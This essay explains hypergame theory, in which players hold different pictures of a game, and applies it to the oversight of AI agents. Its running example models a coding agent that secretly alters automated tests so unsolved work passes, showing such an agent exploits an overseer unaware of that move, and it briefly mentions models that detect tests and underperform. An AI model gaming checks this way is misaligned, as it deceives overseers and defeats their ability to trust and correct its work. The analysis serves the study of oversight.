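# Hypergames and mistaken pictures of the game in AI oversight

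## Games, common knowledge and the oversight of AI systems

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. Hypergame theory, which grew out of it in the 1970s, deals with parties who understand the situation differently. One may not know of a move open to another, or may be wrong about what another wants. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) reviews 49 studies that use hypergame theory, from fields such as cybersecurity, robotics and social simulation.

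Hypergame theory seems naturally suited to the oversight of AI systems. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking many actions with tools, files or accounts. Its overseer is the person, team or institution that tests, checks, corrects or stops it. The agent may have moves that the overseer never thought of, and it may be wrong about why someone is testing it or what the overseer wants. It is harder to determine whether hypergames explain anything here that simpler tools do not, and doing so requires some ordinary game theory.

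### A game between an overseer and a coding agent

A game specifies the players, the actions available to each, their payoffs, and what each player knows when it chooses. An outcome is one action from every player, and a payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome. Suppose a company gives a programming task to a coding agent, which either solves the task or reports failure. Before the result comes back, the overseer must decide whether to accept it as it stands or pay for a review. In each cell below, the overseer's payoff comes first and the agent's second. The numbers are illustrative.

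| | Agent solves the task | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer accepts** | 10, 6 | 2, 3 |
| **Overseer reviews** | 8, 6 | 0, 3 |

A best response is an action that does at least as well as any other against a given choice by the other side. Solving is the agent's best response to both acceptance and review, since in each case it yields 6 and reporting failure yields 3. Reporting failure is therefore strictly dominated, meaning that another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Reviewing is also strictly dominated, because accepting gives the overseer 2 more in either column.

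A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the rest, so that nobody gains by changing course alone. In symbols, with $u_i$ for the payoff of player $i$, $a_i^*$ for its action and $a_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's,

$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every action } a_i \text{ open to } i.$$

Here the only equilibrium is accept and solve, and the overseer expects 10.

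Accepting gives the overseer a higher payoff in both columns, so the overseer can choose it without any opinion about the agent. To expect a payoff of 10 rather than 2, the overseer must also know the agent's payoffs and that the agent acts on them. All of this depends on there being only two columns. If the agent could do something the overseer had not listed, a review that lowers the overseer's payoff by 2 could easily be worthwhile.

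So far each player has chosen a single action, which is called a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to actions. An overseer who reviews a random quarter of the agent's work is using a mixed strategy, and in this game the reviews lower the overseer's payoff by half a point on average, to an expected 9.5. Choosing at random helps when the other side could exploit a predictable choice. In matching pennies, the textbook example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who foresees it, and in the only equilibrium each player shows heads with probability one half. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

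### Common knowledge

Game theorists usually assume that the structure of the game and the rationality of the players are both common knowledge (Bicchieri and Sillari, *Game Theory*, 2005). Players are rational in this sense if they maximize their expected payoffs. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a game between Ann and Bob that helps explain why anyone would assume common knowledge. Ann has a tempting action that pays her 4 if Bob plays right and nothing otherwise, but Bob always earns more from left than from right. If Ann knows Bob's payoffs and knows that he chooses the larger one, she can rule out right. Another of her actions then pays more than the tempting one in every remaining case. Without knowing his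 payoffs, she cannot rule out right. For Bob to count on Ann giving up the tempting action, he has to know that she knows his payoffs. Each further round of elimination requires another level of knowledge about knowledge, and common knowledge includes all of these levels.

Mutual knowledge is weaker than common knowledge, since it requires only that everyone know the thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows it. As soon as one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. The entry also describes an old puzzle in which an announcement changes what people do even though they already know what is announced. Two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook says that at least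 one person is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if the other had seen a clean face, she would have wiped her own at that ring. Each therefore realizes that her own face is messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

Many levels of knowledge can still fall short of common knowledge. Manea's *Bayesian Games* describes a version of the economist Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, in which two players each decide whether to join a project. In good conditions, both gain 0.4 if both join, a player who joins alone loses 0.6, and a player who stays out gets 0. In bad conditions, joining brings a loss whatever the other player does. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and only player 1 sees which hold. If conditions are good, player 1 sends an e-mail, player 2 sends a confirmation,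 player 1 confirms the confirmation, and so on, but each message is lost with probability one half.

Joining pays only if the other player joins with a probability above 0.6. If player 2 has received nothing, either conditions are bad, which has probability 2/3, or they are good and the first message was lost. Player 1 therefore probably stays out, and player 2 should stay out too. If player 1 has sent one message and received no reply, it is twice as likely that the message was lost as that the reply was. Player 2 therefore probably stays out, and player 1 should do the same. The same argument applies after every further message. After fifty messages, both players know that conditions are good, both know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels, yet staying out is still the only choice this reasoning allows. If the good conditions had been common knowledge, joining together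 would have been an equilibrium.

Equilibrium does not generally require common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Two players are at an equilibrium if each correctly guesses the other's move and chooses the best response to it, whatever else they believe. A bad outcome also does not prove that a player has the game wrong. Suppose two people get 2 each for meeting at one place, 1 each for meeting at another and nothing for missing each other. They can know every payoff and still miss each other because each guesses wrongly where the other is heading. Bicchieri and Sillari write that an outcome outside equilibrium requires that some player chose badly or misperceived the situation. That misperception can be about a move or about the game itself.

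### Not seeing a move and not knowing the game

Game theorists distinguish imperfect information from incomplete information. A player has imperfect information when they do not see some move another player makes, and incomplete information when they do not know the structure of the game: who the players are, what they can do or what they want.

The overseer of the coding agent has imperfect information because it chooses between acceptance and review before it learns whether the agent solved the task. Its information is also incomplete if it is unsure of the agent's payoffs. Suppose it assigns a probability of one quarter to the agent getting 7 rather than 3 for reporting failure. An agent with a payoff of 7 reports failure, so the overseer's expected payoff from acceptance falls from 10 to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. John Harsanyi devised the standard treatment of such uncertainty in the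 1960s. It assigns probabilities to possible versions of the game and assumes that the list of versions is common knowledge.

An overseer may also be certain and wrong. If it is sure that reporting failure is worth 3 to the agent, but the true value is 7, it expects a payoff of 10 and gets 2. It gives the correct version of the game no probability because its model of the game does not include that version.

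### What oversight consists of

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) follows the International AI Safety Report in defining control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to "adjust or halt its behavior if it is acting in unwanted ways". In practice, this requires developers to test a system before releasing it, and overseers to check its work, limit its permissions, correct it when it goes wrong and, if necessary, shut it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists ten principles for managing AI agents that largely overlap with these activities, including validated deployment, least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task needs), runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight.

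Each of these activities depends on a picture of what the system can do and what it is pursuing. A test covers only the behaviour somebody thought to check, and it predicts behaviour after release only if the system acts the same way when nobody is testing it. Casper and Mindermann treat this as an open problem, since a model that can detect a test may perform below its ability. Setting permission limits requires some idea of what an agent could do with each permission. A reviewer looks for the faults that this kind of agent tends to produce. To correct an agent, the overseer needs a guess about what it was pursuing, or the correction may remove one symptom and leave the tendency in place. Even shutdown requires knowing which processes are running and what state an unfinished job will leave behind.

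Users of coding agents constantly choose between accepting and reviewing the agent's work, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how they do so in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. That seems plausible, though the counts alone cannot show whether users stepped in at the right moments. This way of working also depends heavily on users knowing what a problem would look like.

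Formal models of this choice exist. In Overman and Bayati's model, the agent acts or asks at each step, while the human trusts or oversees. The human can overrule the agent only when the agent asks and the human oversees. They focus on cases where nobody is hostile but people rely on the agent too much or cannot keep up with it. Both players know the state of the task and the rules. In Tong's (2026) *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, each player sees something that the other cannot.

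In one of Tong's examples, a non-technical chief executive supervises a coding agent that proposes to rewrite the company's login code. The agent has read the code and knows that the rewrite will expose a hidden bug. The executive knows how much she values reliability against speed. By her values, the rewrite is worth −840 with the bug and +430 without it, and she puts the chance of a bug at 0.3. She therefore expects the rewrite to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and would approve it if the agent asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so an agent that foresees her answer does not ask, and the bug goes live.

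The executive is badly informed, but she is not mistaken about the game. She knows that the rewrite may be sound or faulty, how likely each is, and that the agent can ask. Tong assumes that the two sides' shared belief is common knowledge, so the agent also knows that she knows this. The calculation cannot start without that assumption.

Treating an AI system as a player in any of these games assumes only that its behaviour fits the pursuit of some payoff, and implies no view about its mind. Biologists have long used games to model animals that follow fixed programmes. In the hawk–dove game, which Bicchieri and Sillari describe, hawks always escalate a fight and doves retreat from hawks. If the prize is worth $B$ and an injury reduces an animal's payoff by $C$, with $C$ larger than $B$, the population settles at a share $B/C$ of hawks without any animal reasoning about the game.

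Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that a player's choices cannot define the payoffs in a game, and that the idea of an experiment to discover them is misleading. The coding table shows part of the difficulty. If an agent solves the task every time, its choices don't show whether reporting failure is worth 3 to it or 5. The payoffs that an overseer writes down for an AI system are therefore a hypothesis about its behaviour across many situations, including some that have not come up yet, and the hypothesis can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices.

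Hypergame theorists drop the assumption that the game is common knowledge. In the framework that Trencsenyi and colleagues survey, each player has its own game, which may differ from the others' in its players, actions or preferences. An overseer whose table has two columns might then face an agent whose table has three, or an agent that mistakes a real task for a test.

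## What a hypergame is

The operational researcher Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977, in a three-page paper in the journal *Omega*. Chaib-draa (2001), in *Hypergame Analysis in Multiagent Environments*, traces earlier attempts to bring misperception into game theory back to at least 1956, and Harsanyi's work on incomplete information came out about a decade before Bennett's paper. But Bennett's proposal was unusually simple. An analyst writes down a separate game for each player, instead of adding uncertainty to one game, and supposes that each player chooses sensibly within its own. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, point out that this explains how a player can find an opponent's move irrational when the move makes sense in the game the opponent has in mind.

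### The fall of France

In 1979 Bennett and Malcolm Dando applied the idea to the German invasion of France in May 1940. The main attack came through the Ardennes, wooded hills between the fortified Maginot Line to the south and the plains of Belgium to the north. The French had disregarded this route because they thought an attack there was infeasible. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel reworked the case in 1984. *HYPANT* (Brumley 2003), a thesis on software for analysing hypergames, gives the preference orders from their version.

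France can defend the Maginot Line or move its army north. France believes Germany also has two options. The numbers below show each country's ranking of the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with France's first.

| French picture | Germany attacks the Maginot Line | Germany attacks in the north |
|---|---|---|
| **France defends the Maginot Line** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| **France moves north** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

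In this game, Germany does better by attacking in the north whatever France does, so France should expect a northern attack and move north to meet it. The French also planned to bring these troops back south if the Germans attacked the Maginot Line. Brumley writes that Bennett and Dando thought this plan had no flaw in game-theoretic terms, since it covered every German option that the French could see.

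The German picture has a third column, so the ranks run from 1 to 6.

| German picture | Germany attacks the Maginot Line | Germany attacks in the north | Germany attacks through the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France defends the Maginot Line** | 6, 1 | 1, 5 | 3, 4 |
| **France moves north** | 5, 2 | 4, 3 | 2, 6 |

If France moves north, Germany's best response is to attack through the Ardennes, which gives it its favourite outcome. If France stays at the Maginot Line, Germany does better in the north. Germany therefore had to predict the French move, and in this model it could because it knew how the French pictured the game. The Ardennes route was valuable to Germany largely because the French had not counted on it. If the French had known about the third column, and the Germans had known that they did, Germany could not have predicted the French move this way, because in every cell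 of the German table one side or the other would rather have done something else.

The tables also differ on France's preferences. In the French table, France would rather meet a northern attack than be in the north while the Germans attack the Maginot Line. The German table ranks these two outcomes in the opposite order. This mistake made no difference because it didn't change any best response, and the same is probably true of many mistakes about a game.

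It is unclear how much such an analysis explains, because analysts chose the preference orders decades later, knowing how the campaign had ended, and anyone free to choose the players' pictures of the game can make many outcomes look reasonable. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) automates this kind of reconstruction. Its program starts from a base game, which is the interaction as an outside observer would write it down, and an outcome that seems irrational. It then searches for subjective games, one for each player, in which the moves would have been rational. One test case is mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would get a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other did.

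The fall of France is a better case than most because the missing column doesn't depend on guesses about preferences. The French had no plan for an attack through the Ardennes. The exact ranking of the outcomes is more speculative, and six outcomes are very few for a military campaign. Bennett and a colleague defended such drastic simplification in a 1982 paper, arguing that building a small model forces the modeller to decide which features to include and how they fit together.

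### The definition

Trencsenyi and colleagues define a hypergame as

$$H = (N, \{G_i\}_{i \in N}), \qquad G_i = (N_i, A_i, R_i).$$

$N$ is the set of players who are really involved, and $G_i$ is the subjective game of player $i$. Within $G_i$, $N_i$ is the set of players that $i$ believes are involved. For each player $j$ in $N_i$, $A_{ij}$ is the set of actions that $i$ believes $j$ has. $A_i$ contains every combination of these actions, so it is the set of outcomes that $i$ considers possible. $R_i$ contains a ranking $R_{ij}$ for each player $j$, which is how $i$ believes $j$ orders those outcomes. Hypergame analysts usually prefer rankings to numerical payoffs because exact numbers are hard to justify in real conflicts, but the definition works equally well with payoffs.

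Here $F$ stands for France and $G$ for Germany. $A_{FG}$, France's view of Germany's actions, contains the attacks on the Maginot Line and in the north. $A_{GG}$, Germany's view of its own actions, also contains the attack through the Ardennes, and France's mistake about German options was to leave that attack out.

Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, use such comparisons to define misperception exactly. Player $i$ misperceives the set of players if $N_i \neq N$. Its view of player $j$'s actions and payoffs is judged against $j$'s own view, so $i$ misperceives $j$'s actions if $A_{ij} \neq A_{jj}$, and $j$'s payoffs if the payoffs it attributes to $j$ differ from those in $j$'s own game.

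One consequence is that players in this framework, unlike real ones, cannot be wrong about their own actions or payoffs. For example, a real overseer may believe that it can halt a running process when the stop command no longer works. *General hypergame analysis within the graph model for conflict resolution* (2018) extends the framework to cover players who misperceive themselves. Trencsenyi instead allows for such errors by judging every picture against a base game. His version is narrower in other respects, since he assumes that everyone knows who is playing and that nobody believes in an action that is not in the base game.

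Each player chooses from the actions it believes it has, so the outcome is a combination of actions from the sets $A_{ii}$. Some player's subjective game may not include that outcome. When Germany attacked through the Ardennes and France moved north, the outcome was one France had never ranked. Hypergame theorists call this a strategic surprise. They also use the term more loosely for an outcome that a player had considered but ruled out.

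In the simplest kind of hypergame, each player assumes its own subjective game is common knowledge. France, for instance, assumes that Germany also sees only two German options. Sasaki and Kijima note that no player can then know the whole hypergame, which exists only from the analyst's point of view. To use the model, an analyst has to draw both the French and the German tables, which requires knowing about the Ardennes route and knowing that the French have left it out.

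### Ways of being wrong

A company leaves a player out of its game if it asks a high price for a contract because it wrongly thinks nobody else is bidding. A bidder at an auction makes the opposite mistake, adding a player, if she raises her offer to beat a rival whom the auctioneer has made up. The definitions above cannot represent her mistake, because they require $N_i$ to be a subset of $N$. The framework that Muhong Wang, Keith Hipel and Niall Fraser published in 1988 is more permissive. As Trencsenyi and colleagues describe it, a player "underperceives" a part of the game if its picture omits something real, and "overperceives" it if its picture includes something that does not exist.

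Missing actions have received much of the attention in studies of surprise. *Nationalization of the Suez Canal* (Shupe, Wright and colleagues, 1980) treats Egypt's takeover of the canal in 1956 as a strategic surprise in the same sense as the attack through the Ardennes. The survey by Trencsenyi and colleagues gives a much smaller example, a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not recognise scissors as a possible move. In this player's picture of the game, paper can never lose, because it beats rock and draws with paper. The player therefore has good reason to choose paper every time, and the opponent can win every time with scissors.

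A column can be missing from a player's game because the player dismissed the option or because the player never thought of it. The French knew about the Ardennes but judged an attack there unworkable, while the player in the rock-paper-scissors example is unaware of scissors. A hypergame represents both cases in the same way, and only the formal theories of unawareness distinguish them.

People also respond to moves that the other side cannot make. A burglar may avoid a house because of an alarm sticker when the house has no alarm. In the notation above, the burglar's $A_{ij}$ contains an action that is missing from the householder's $A_{jj}$. Such an error often goes unnoticed, because a burglar who stays away never learns whether the alarm was real.

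Players can also know every move but be wrong about what the other side wants. Chaib-draa describes two companies that can each cooperate or be aggressive. Each ranks peaceful coexistence first, then attacking without retaliation, then mutual aggression, and being attacked without replying last. But each wrongly believes that the other would rather attack an unresisting rival than coexist. Each therefore expects the other to be aggressive whatever happens, so both choose aggression to avoid their worst outcome. If they had known each other's preferences, they could have settled on cooperation.

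Kovach and colleagues note that these mistakes can occur together. A mistake about one part of the game often produces others. For example, a player who leaves out an action also leaves out every outcome in which someone takes it, and so has no ranking of those outcomes for any player.

### Levels

In 1940 Germany knew its own options and also knew that France had a different picture of the game. The simple definition of a hypergame cannot represent Germany's knowledge of that difference, so Wang, Hipel and Fraser arranged hypergames in levels, according to how deep the players' beliefs about each other go.

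At level 0, neither player misperceives the game, so the hypergame is an ordinary game. Each player knows what the other can do and wants, and knows that the other knows this. At level 1, the players see different games without realizing it, and each assumes the other sees the same game.

At level 2, at least one player knows that the players' pictures of the game differ, though the others may be as unsuspecting as at level 1. Each player now has a hypergame in mind, made up of its own picture of the game and its idea of everyone else's. Brumley classifies the fall of France as level 2 because Germany had an accurate idea of the French picture, while France assumed that both sides saw the same game.

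At level 3 a player also has beliefs about what others believe about players' pictures of the game, including its own. The Allied landings of June 1944 are the usual example. The Allies could invade at Normandy or at Calais, and the Germans could defend either place. Both sides knew these options, but the Germans were wrong about which the Allies preferred. They thought that Calais was the real target and Normandy a feint, and that the Allies believed the feint had drawn the German defence to Normandy. The Allies knew this because they had worked to create these beliefs, partly by letting the Germans find out that the Allies were buying maps of the Calais region. So the Allies thought that the Germans thought that the Allies thought the feint had worked. In the analysis that Brumley reproduces, the Allies land in Normandy while the Germans defend Calais. The Germans had included a Normandy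 landing in their picture of the game but had ruled it out, so this was a strategic surprise in the looser sense.

Levels can be added without limit, but a hypergame of level $n$ with $p$ players contains $p^n$ games. With two players, there are 2 games at level 1, 4 at level 2 and 8 at level 3. With five players, there are 125 at level 3. Fraser and Hipel thought it unnecessary to go beyond level 3. Trencsenyi and colleagues also stop there, partly to keep the calculations manageable and partly because experiments suggest that people seldom reason more than three levels deep. Because those experiments were on people, they do not settle how many levels a model of AI agents should include.

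### A coding agent with a third action

Suppose the agent in the earlier coding example can also alter the automated tests used to check its code, so that they pass even though the task remains unsolved. If the overseer accepts the work, a faulty program goes into use, the overseer loses 20, and the agent gets 8. If the overseer reviews the work, it finds the altered tests and loses only 3, and the agent gets nothing. The table below shows all the payoffs, with the overseer's first.

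| | Agent solves the task | Agent reports failure | Agent alters the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overseer accepts** | 10, 6 | 2, 3 | −20, 8 |
| **Overseer reviews** | 8, 6 | 0, 3 | −3, 0 |

This is the base game. The overseer has never thought of the third column, so its own table still has two. Writing $o$ for the overseer and $c$ for the coding agent, the hypergame at level 1 is

$$H^1 = \{G_o, G_c\},$$

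where $G_o$ is the table with two columns and $G_c$ is the table with three. The pictures agree on who is playing, on the overseer's actions and on every payoff in the first two columns. They differ in the agent's actions:

$$A_{oc} = \{\text{solve}, \text{report failure}\}, \qquad A_{cc} = \{\text{solve}, \text{report failure}, \text{alter tests}\}.$$

Because this is a level 1 hypergame, the agent assumes its own table is common knowledge. It acts as though the overseer also had three columns and had considered altered tests when deciding whether to order a review. The overseer acts as though there were only two columns. Both are wrong about the other's picture of the game, but only the overseer is wrong about the base game.

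At level 2 the agent knows that the overseer's table is incomplete. Each side now has a small hypergame of its own:

$$H^2 = \{H_o, H_c\}, \qquad H_o = \{G_{oo}, G_{oc}\}, \qquad H_c = \{G_{co}, G_{cc}\}.$$

The first letter shows whose belief it is, and the second shows whose picture the belief is about.

| Game | Whose picture it describes | Agent's actions in it |
|---|---|---|
| $G_{oo}$ | The overseer's own | solve, report failure |
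| $G_{oc}$ | The agent's, as the overseer imagines it | solve, report failure |
| $G_{co}$ | The overseer's, as the agent imagines it | solve, report failure |
| $G_{cc}$ | The agent's own | solve, report failure, alter tests |

The overseer's two games are the same, so the overseer is no better informed than at level 1. The payoffs have not changed. The only new element is $G_{co}$, which lets the agent forecast the overseer's choice from the table the overseer actually uses. This forecast can change what the agent does.

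In a level 3 version, the overseer has found out about altered tests, but the agent does not know this. The overseer therefore believes that the agent believes that the overseer sees only two columns. The overseer now has the informational advantage that the agent had at level 2, and keeps it while the agent's picture of the game is out of date.

In the base game, −20 and −3 are the payoffs the overseer would assign if it understood what had happened. It cannot have assigned them itself, because it has never considered the outcomes they belong to. In the agent's table, they are what the agent believes those payoffs would be, and the example assumes the agent is right. If the agent alters the tests and the overseer accepts the work, the result is a strategic surprise in the strict sense. The overseer may not notice for a long time, since it would also see passing tests if the agent had solved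 the task.

The overseer could not have drawn the full table before learning about the third action. Somebody else could have, such as a tester who had seen another agent do the same thing, or an investigator after an accident. An overseer can more easily use a hypergame when the agent is the mistaken one, because the overseer may know which options or aims the agent is wrong about.

### How far the idea has spread

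Early researchers applied hypergames to many subjects besides war. Giesen and Bennett (1979), in *Aristotle's fallacy*, studied decisions under misperception in oil shipping, and others analysed environmental disputes and football hooliganism. Most of this work explained past conflicts or explored hypothetical ones, and did not help anyone decide what to do at the time.

Much of the literature still uses hypergames only from an analyst's point of view. For their survey, Trencsenyi and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "hypergame theory" in April 2026 and got 380 results. They removed 29 duplicates, 18 papers in languages other than English and 8 surveys, then another 202 papers that mentioned hypergames only in passing, used the word as a metaphor or did not build a hypergame model. Of the remaining 123, 74 took only the analyst's point of view. In the other 49, the hypergame affects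 how an agent in the model reasons or acts, and these are the ones that might be usable for artificial agents.

Of the 49 papers, 36 build on Bennett's framework or its extension by Wang, Hipel and Fraser. Another 11 use the hypergame normal form, which Russell Vane developed for military planning. This form describes the situation from one player's side and assigns probabilities to the ways the opponent might be reasoning. The remaining two combine both approaches. Thirty-three papers model repeated interaction and 16 model a single round, whereas older studies mostly treated a conflict as one decision.

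Cybersecurity is the most active field of application. The research community is small: two pairs of authors wrote nearly a third of the papers, and the survey describes hypergame theory as a niche field that is not yet widely adopted. A few recent papers apply it to large language models, for example to study how the models reason in guessing games. Trencsenyi and colleagues sort the literature into six areas, none of which is the oversight of AI systems, though they list misalignment between humans and artificial agents as an unexplored opportunity.

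## Predicting the outcome of a hypergame

When an ordinary game has a single equilibrium, every player can work it out, and the analyst predicts that they will play it. Players in a hypergame work from different payoff tables, so their solutions may not match. Analysts therefore solve each player's table separately to find that player's move, then combine the moves to predict the outcome.

### Hyper Nash equilibrium

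A Nash action is an action that belongs to at least one Nash equilibrium of a game. As Sasaki and Kijima define it, a combination of moves $a^*$ is a hyper Nash equilibrium if every player chooses a Nash action of its own subjective game:

$$a_i^* \in N_i(G_i) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

Here $N_i(G_i)$ is the set of player $i$'s Nash actions in $G_i$. Each move only has to be a Nash action in the table of the player who makes it, so the moves need not be good replies to one another.

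In *Preservation of Misperceptions*, Sasaki and Kijima work through a small example in which two players are each wrong about how the other ranks the outcomes. The first player chooses between A and B, and the second between X and Y. The ranks run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and the first player's rank is listed first.

| | First player's picture: X | First player's picture: Y | Second player's picture: X | Second player's picture: Y |
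|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |

The first player thinks the other will choose Y whatever happens, so the only equilibrium it sees is B with Y, and it chooses B. The second player sees two equilibria, A with X and B with Y, and might choose either X or Y. This hypergame therefore has two hyper Nash equilibria, B with X and B with Y. If the outcome is B with X, both players are surprised, because the first expected Y and the second expected A.

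B with Y surprises neither player, because it is an equilibrium in both tables. Sasaki and Kijima call such a combination a stable hyper Nash equilibrium. Trencsenyi calls it strong, and uses "weak" for the ordinary version, in which each move only has to belong to some equilibrium of the mover's own game. Trencsenyi and colleagues, however, use "hypergame Nash equilibrium" in their survey for the strong version alone.

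A strong equilibrium can still be a poor result. Both players actually prefer A with X to every other outcome, and it would be an equilibrium if they understood each other. The first player never tries A because it is wrong about what the other wants. Sasaki and Kijima prove that if players are mistaken only about each other's payoffs, every strong equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the base game. Such a hypergame therefore has no strong equilibrium if none of its hyper Nash equilibria is an equilibrium of the base game.

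*Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games*, by Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima, shows that the ordinary version always exists in a finite hypergame that allows mixed strategies. Nash's theorem gives every subjective game at least one equilibrium, and the analyst takes each player's part from its own game. Without mixed strategies, a player whose own game has no equilibrium has no Nash action, and the method gives no prediction. The existence result is weaker than Nash's, because it guarantees only that each player has something to play.

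### Solving the coding example

In the coding example, the agent can alter the automated tests, but the overseer has never thought of this. The agent's payoff for solving the task is always 3 higher than for reporting failure, so the calculation can omit the column for reporting failure. The rest of the base game is below, with the overseer's payoff first.

| | Agent solves the task | Agent alters the tests |
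|---|---|---|
| **Overseer accepts** | 10, 6 | −20, 8 |
| **Overseer reviews** | 8, 6 | −3, 0 |

Suppose first that this table is common knowledge. In every cell one side would rather have done something else, so the only equilibrium is mixed. Let the overseer review with probability $r$. Altering then pays the agent $8(1-r)$ on average and solving pays 6, and these are equal when $r = 1/4$. If the agent alters the tests with probability $q$, the overseer's two choices are worth

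$$\text{accept: } 10 - 30q, \qquad \text{review: } 8 - 11q.$$

They are equal when $19q = 2$, so $q = 2/19$, or about 10.5%. The overseer's expected payoff is $130/19$, about 6.8.

At level 1, the overseer's table still lacks the third action. The only equilibrium in that table is accept and solve, so the overseer always accepts. The agent has the full table and assumes the overseer has it too, so it alters the tests with probability 2/19, as before. At level 2, the agent knows which table the overseer is using, so it expects the overseer to accept. Altering the tests then gives the agent a payoff of 8, compared with 6 for solving, so it always alters them.

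| | Overseer | Agent | Overseer expects | Overseer gets on average | Agent gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full game is common knowledge** | reviews 1/4 of the time | alters 2/19 of the time | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6 |
| **Level 1** | always accepts | alters 2/19 of the time | 10 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| **Level 2** | always accepts | always alters | 10 | −20 | 8 |

On these figures, the overseer loses nothing through its ignorance at level 1. The agent alters the tests just often enough to make acceptance and review equally good for the overseer, so an overseer who never reviews does as well as an informed one. The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors when one player doesn't know about scissors and always chooses paper. An opponent who assumes that both know the full game plays each move a third of the time, so paper breaks even on average. The ignorant player starts to lose once the opponent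 knows about that ignorance.

The level 1 result is fragile, though. If the agent expects a review a quarter of the time, solving the task and altering the tests are both worth 6 to it, so it has no reason of its own to alter the tests in 2/19 of tasks rather than in half or all of them. The equilibrium frequency is 2/19 because any other would give an informed overseer a reason to change its behaviour, but this overseer's table has no column for altering the tests. The level 2 prediction requires only that the agent does better by altering the tests undetected than by solving the task. If the 8 in the table were a 5, the agent would solve the task at every level, and the column missing from the overseer's picture would do no harm.

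This hypergame has no strong equilibrium, even with mixed strategies, because the two tables have no equilibrium in common. The only equilibrium in the overseer's table is accept and solve, and the only one in the agent's table is the mixture. At level 1 the agent could also detect its mistake, since it expects a review in a quarter of tasks and never gets one.

### Do players choose equilibrium moves?

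Sasaki (2014), in *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames*, objects to the usual way of solving hypergames above level 1. An analyst finds an equilibrium in the game that one player attributes to another, assumes the other will play its part in that equilibrium, and works out the first player's best reply. Sasaki points out that people may not play equilibria. Common knowledge of the game and of everyone's rationality implies only that players choose rationalizable actions, which are those left after repeatedly removing every action that is never a best response to the actions that remain. Sasaki also sees no good reason to stop at a fixed level, since the other player's action depends on what it thinks the first player thinks.

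Sasaki's alternative, subjective rationalizability, applies the same reasoning to each belief in the hierarchy. An action qualifies if it is a best response to moves that the player thinks the others regard as best responses, and so on down. Although the hierarchy never ends, Sasaki proves that it can be cut short wherever somebody in it takes the game to be common knowledge. From that point down, the ordinary rationalizable actions give the same answer.

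The two methods can give different predictions. In Sasaki's example, each player has three actions, and the game that the first player attributes to the second has one pure-strategy equilibrium, which gives each player a payoff of 1. The usual method predicts that the first player will choose its part of that equilibrium. But the second player's other two actions are also rationalizable, and against either of them the first player would get 0 from the equilibrium action and 3 from a different one. Sasaki's method allows both choices. It reflects more accurately what the beliefs imply, but it predicts less, and in some games it doesn't rule out any actions.

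For the coding agent at level 1, it allows both solving and altering and gives no frequency for either. That seems about right, given how weakly the 2/19 was supported. At level 2 it gives the same answer as before. Accepting is better than reviewing in both columns of the overseer's table, so the agent can count on acceptance without assuming that anybody plays an equilibrium.

### Vane's table for planners

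The methods so far are for an analyst who can see every player's picture, whereas Vane's hypergame normal form is for one side that has to decide what to do. It starts with the payoff table as the planner sees it, with the planner's options as rows and the opponent's as columns. Above the table, the planner lists several ways the opponent might be thinking, one per line. Each line gives a probability for every column, and the planner also estimates how likely each way of thinking is. Kovach and colleagues explain that a zero means the opponent does not know of the move or has dismissed it. Averaging the lines, weighted by these likelihoods, gives a single forecast of the opponent's behaviour.

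Vane (2005), in *Planning for Terrorist-Caused Emergencies*, gives the example of a shopping mall fire that may be a trap for the firefighters. The planner considers several kinds of attacker, from a lone actor to an organised cell, and the weighted forecast gives a 69% chance that there is only a fire. Sending firefighters straight in scores −1 if there is only a fire and −5 otherwise, for an average of −2.24. A cautious approach with police and a tactical team scores −2 if there is only a fire and −3 at worst, for a slightly better average of about −2.10.

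Vane does not trust such averages on their own, because the planner's probabilities never come from knowing everything that might happen. He therefore adds a term for the worst case:

$$\text{HEU}(s, g) = (1-g)\,\text{EU}(s, \text{belief}) + g\,\text{EU}(s, \text{worst case}).$$

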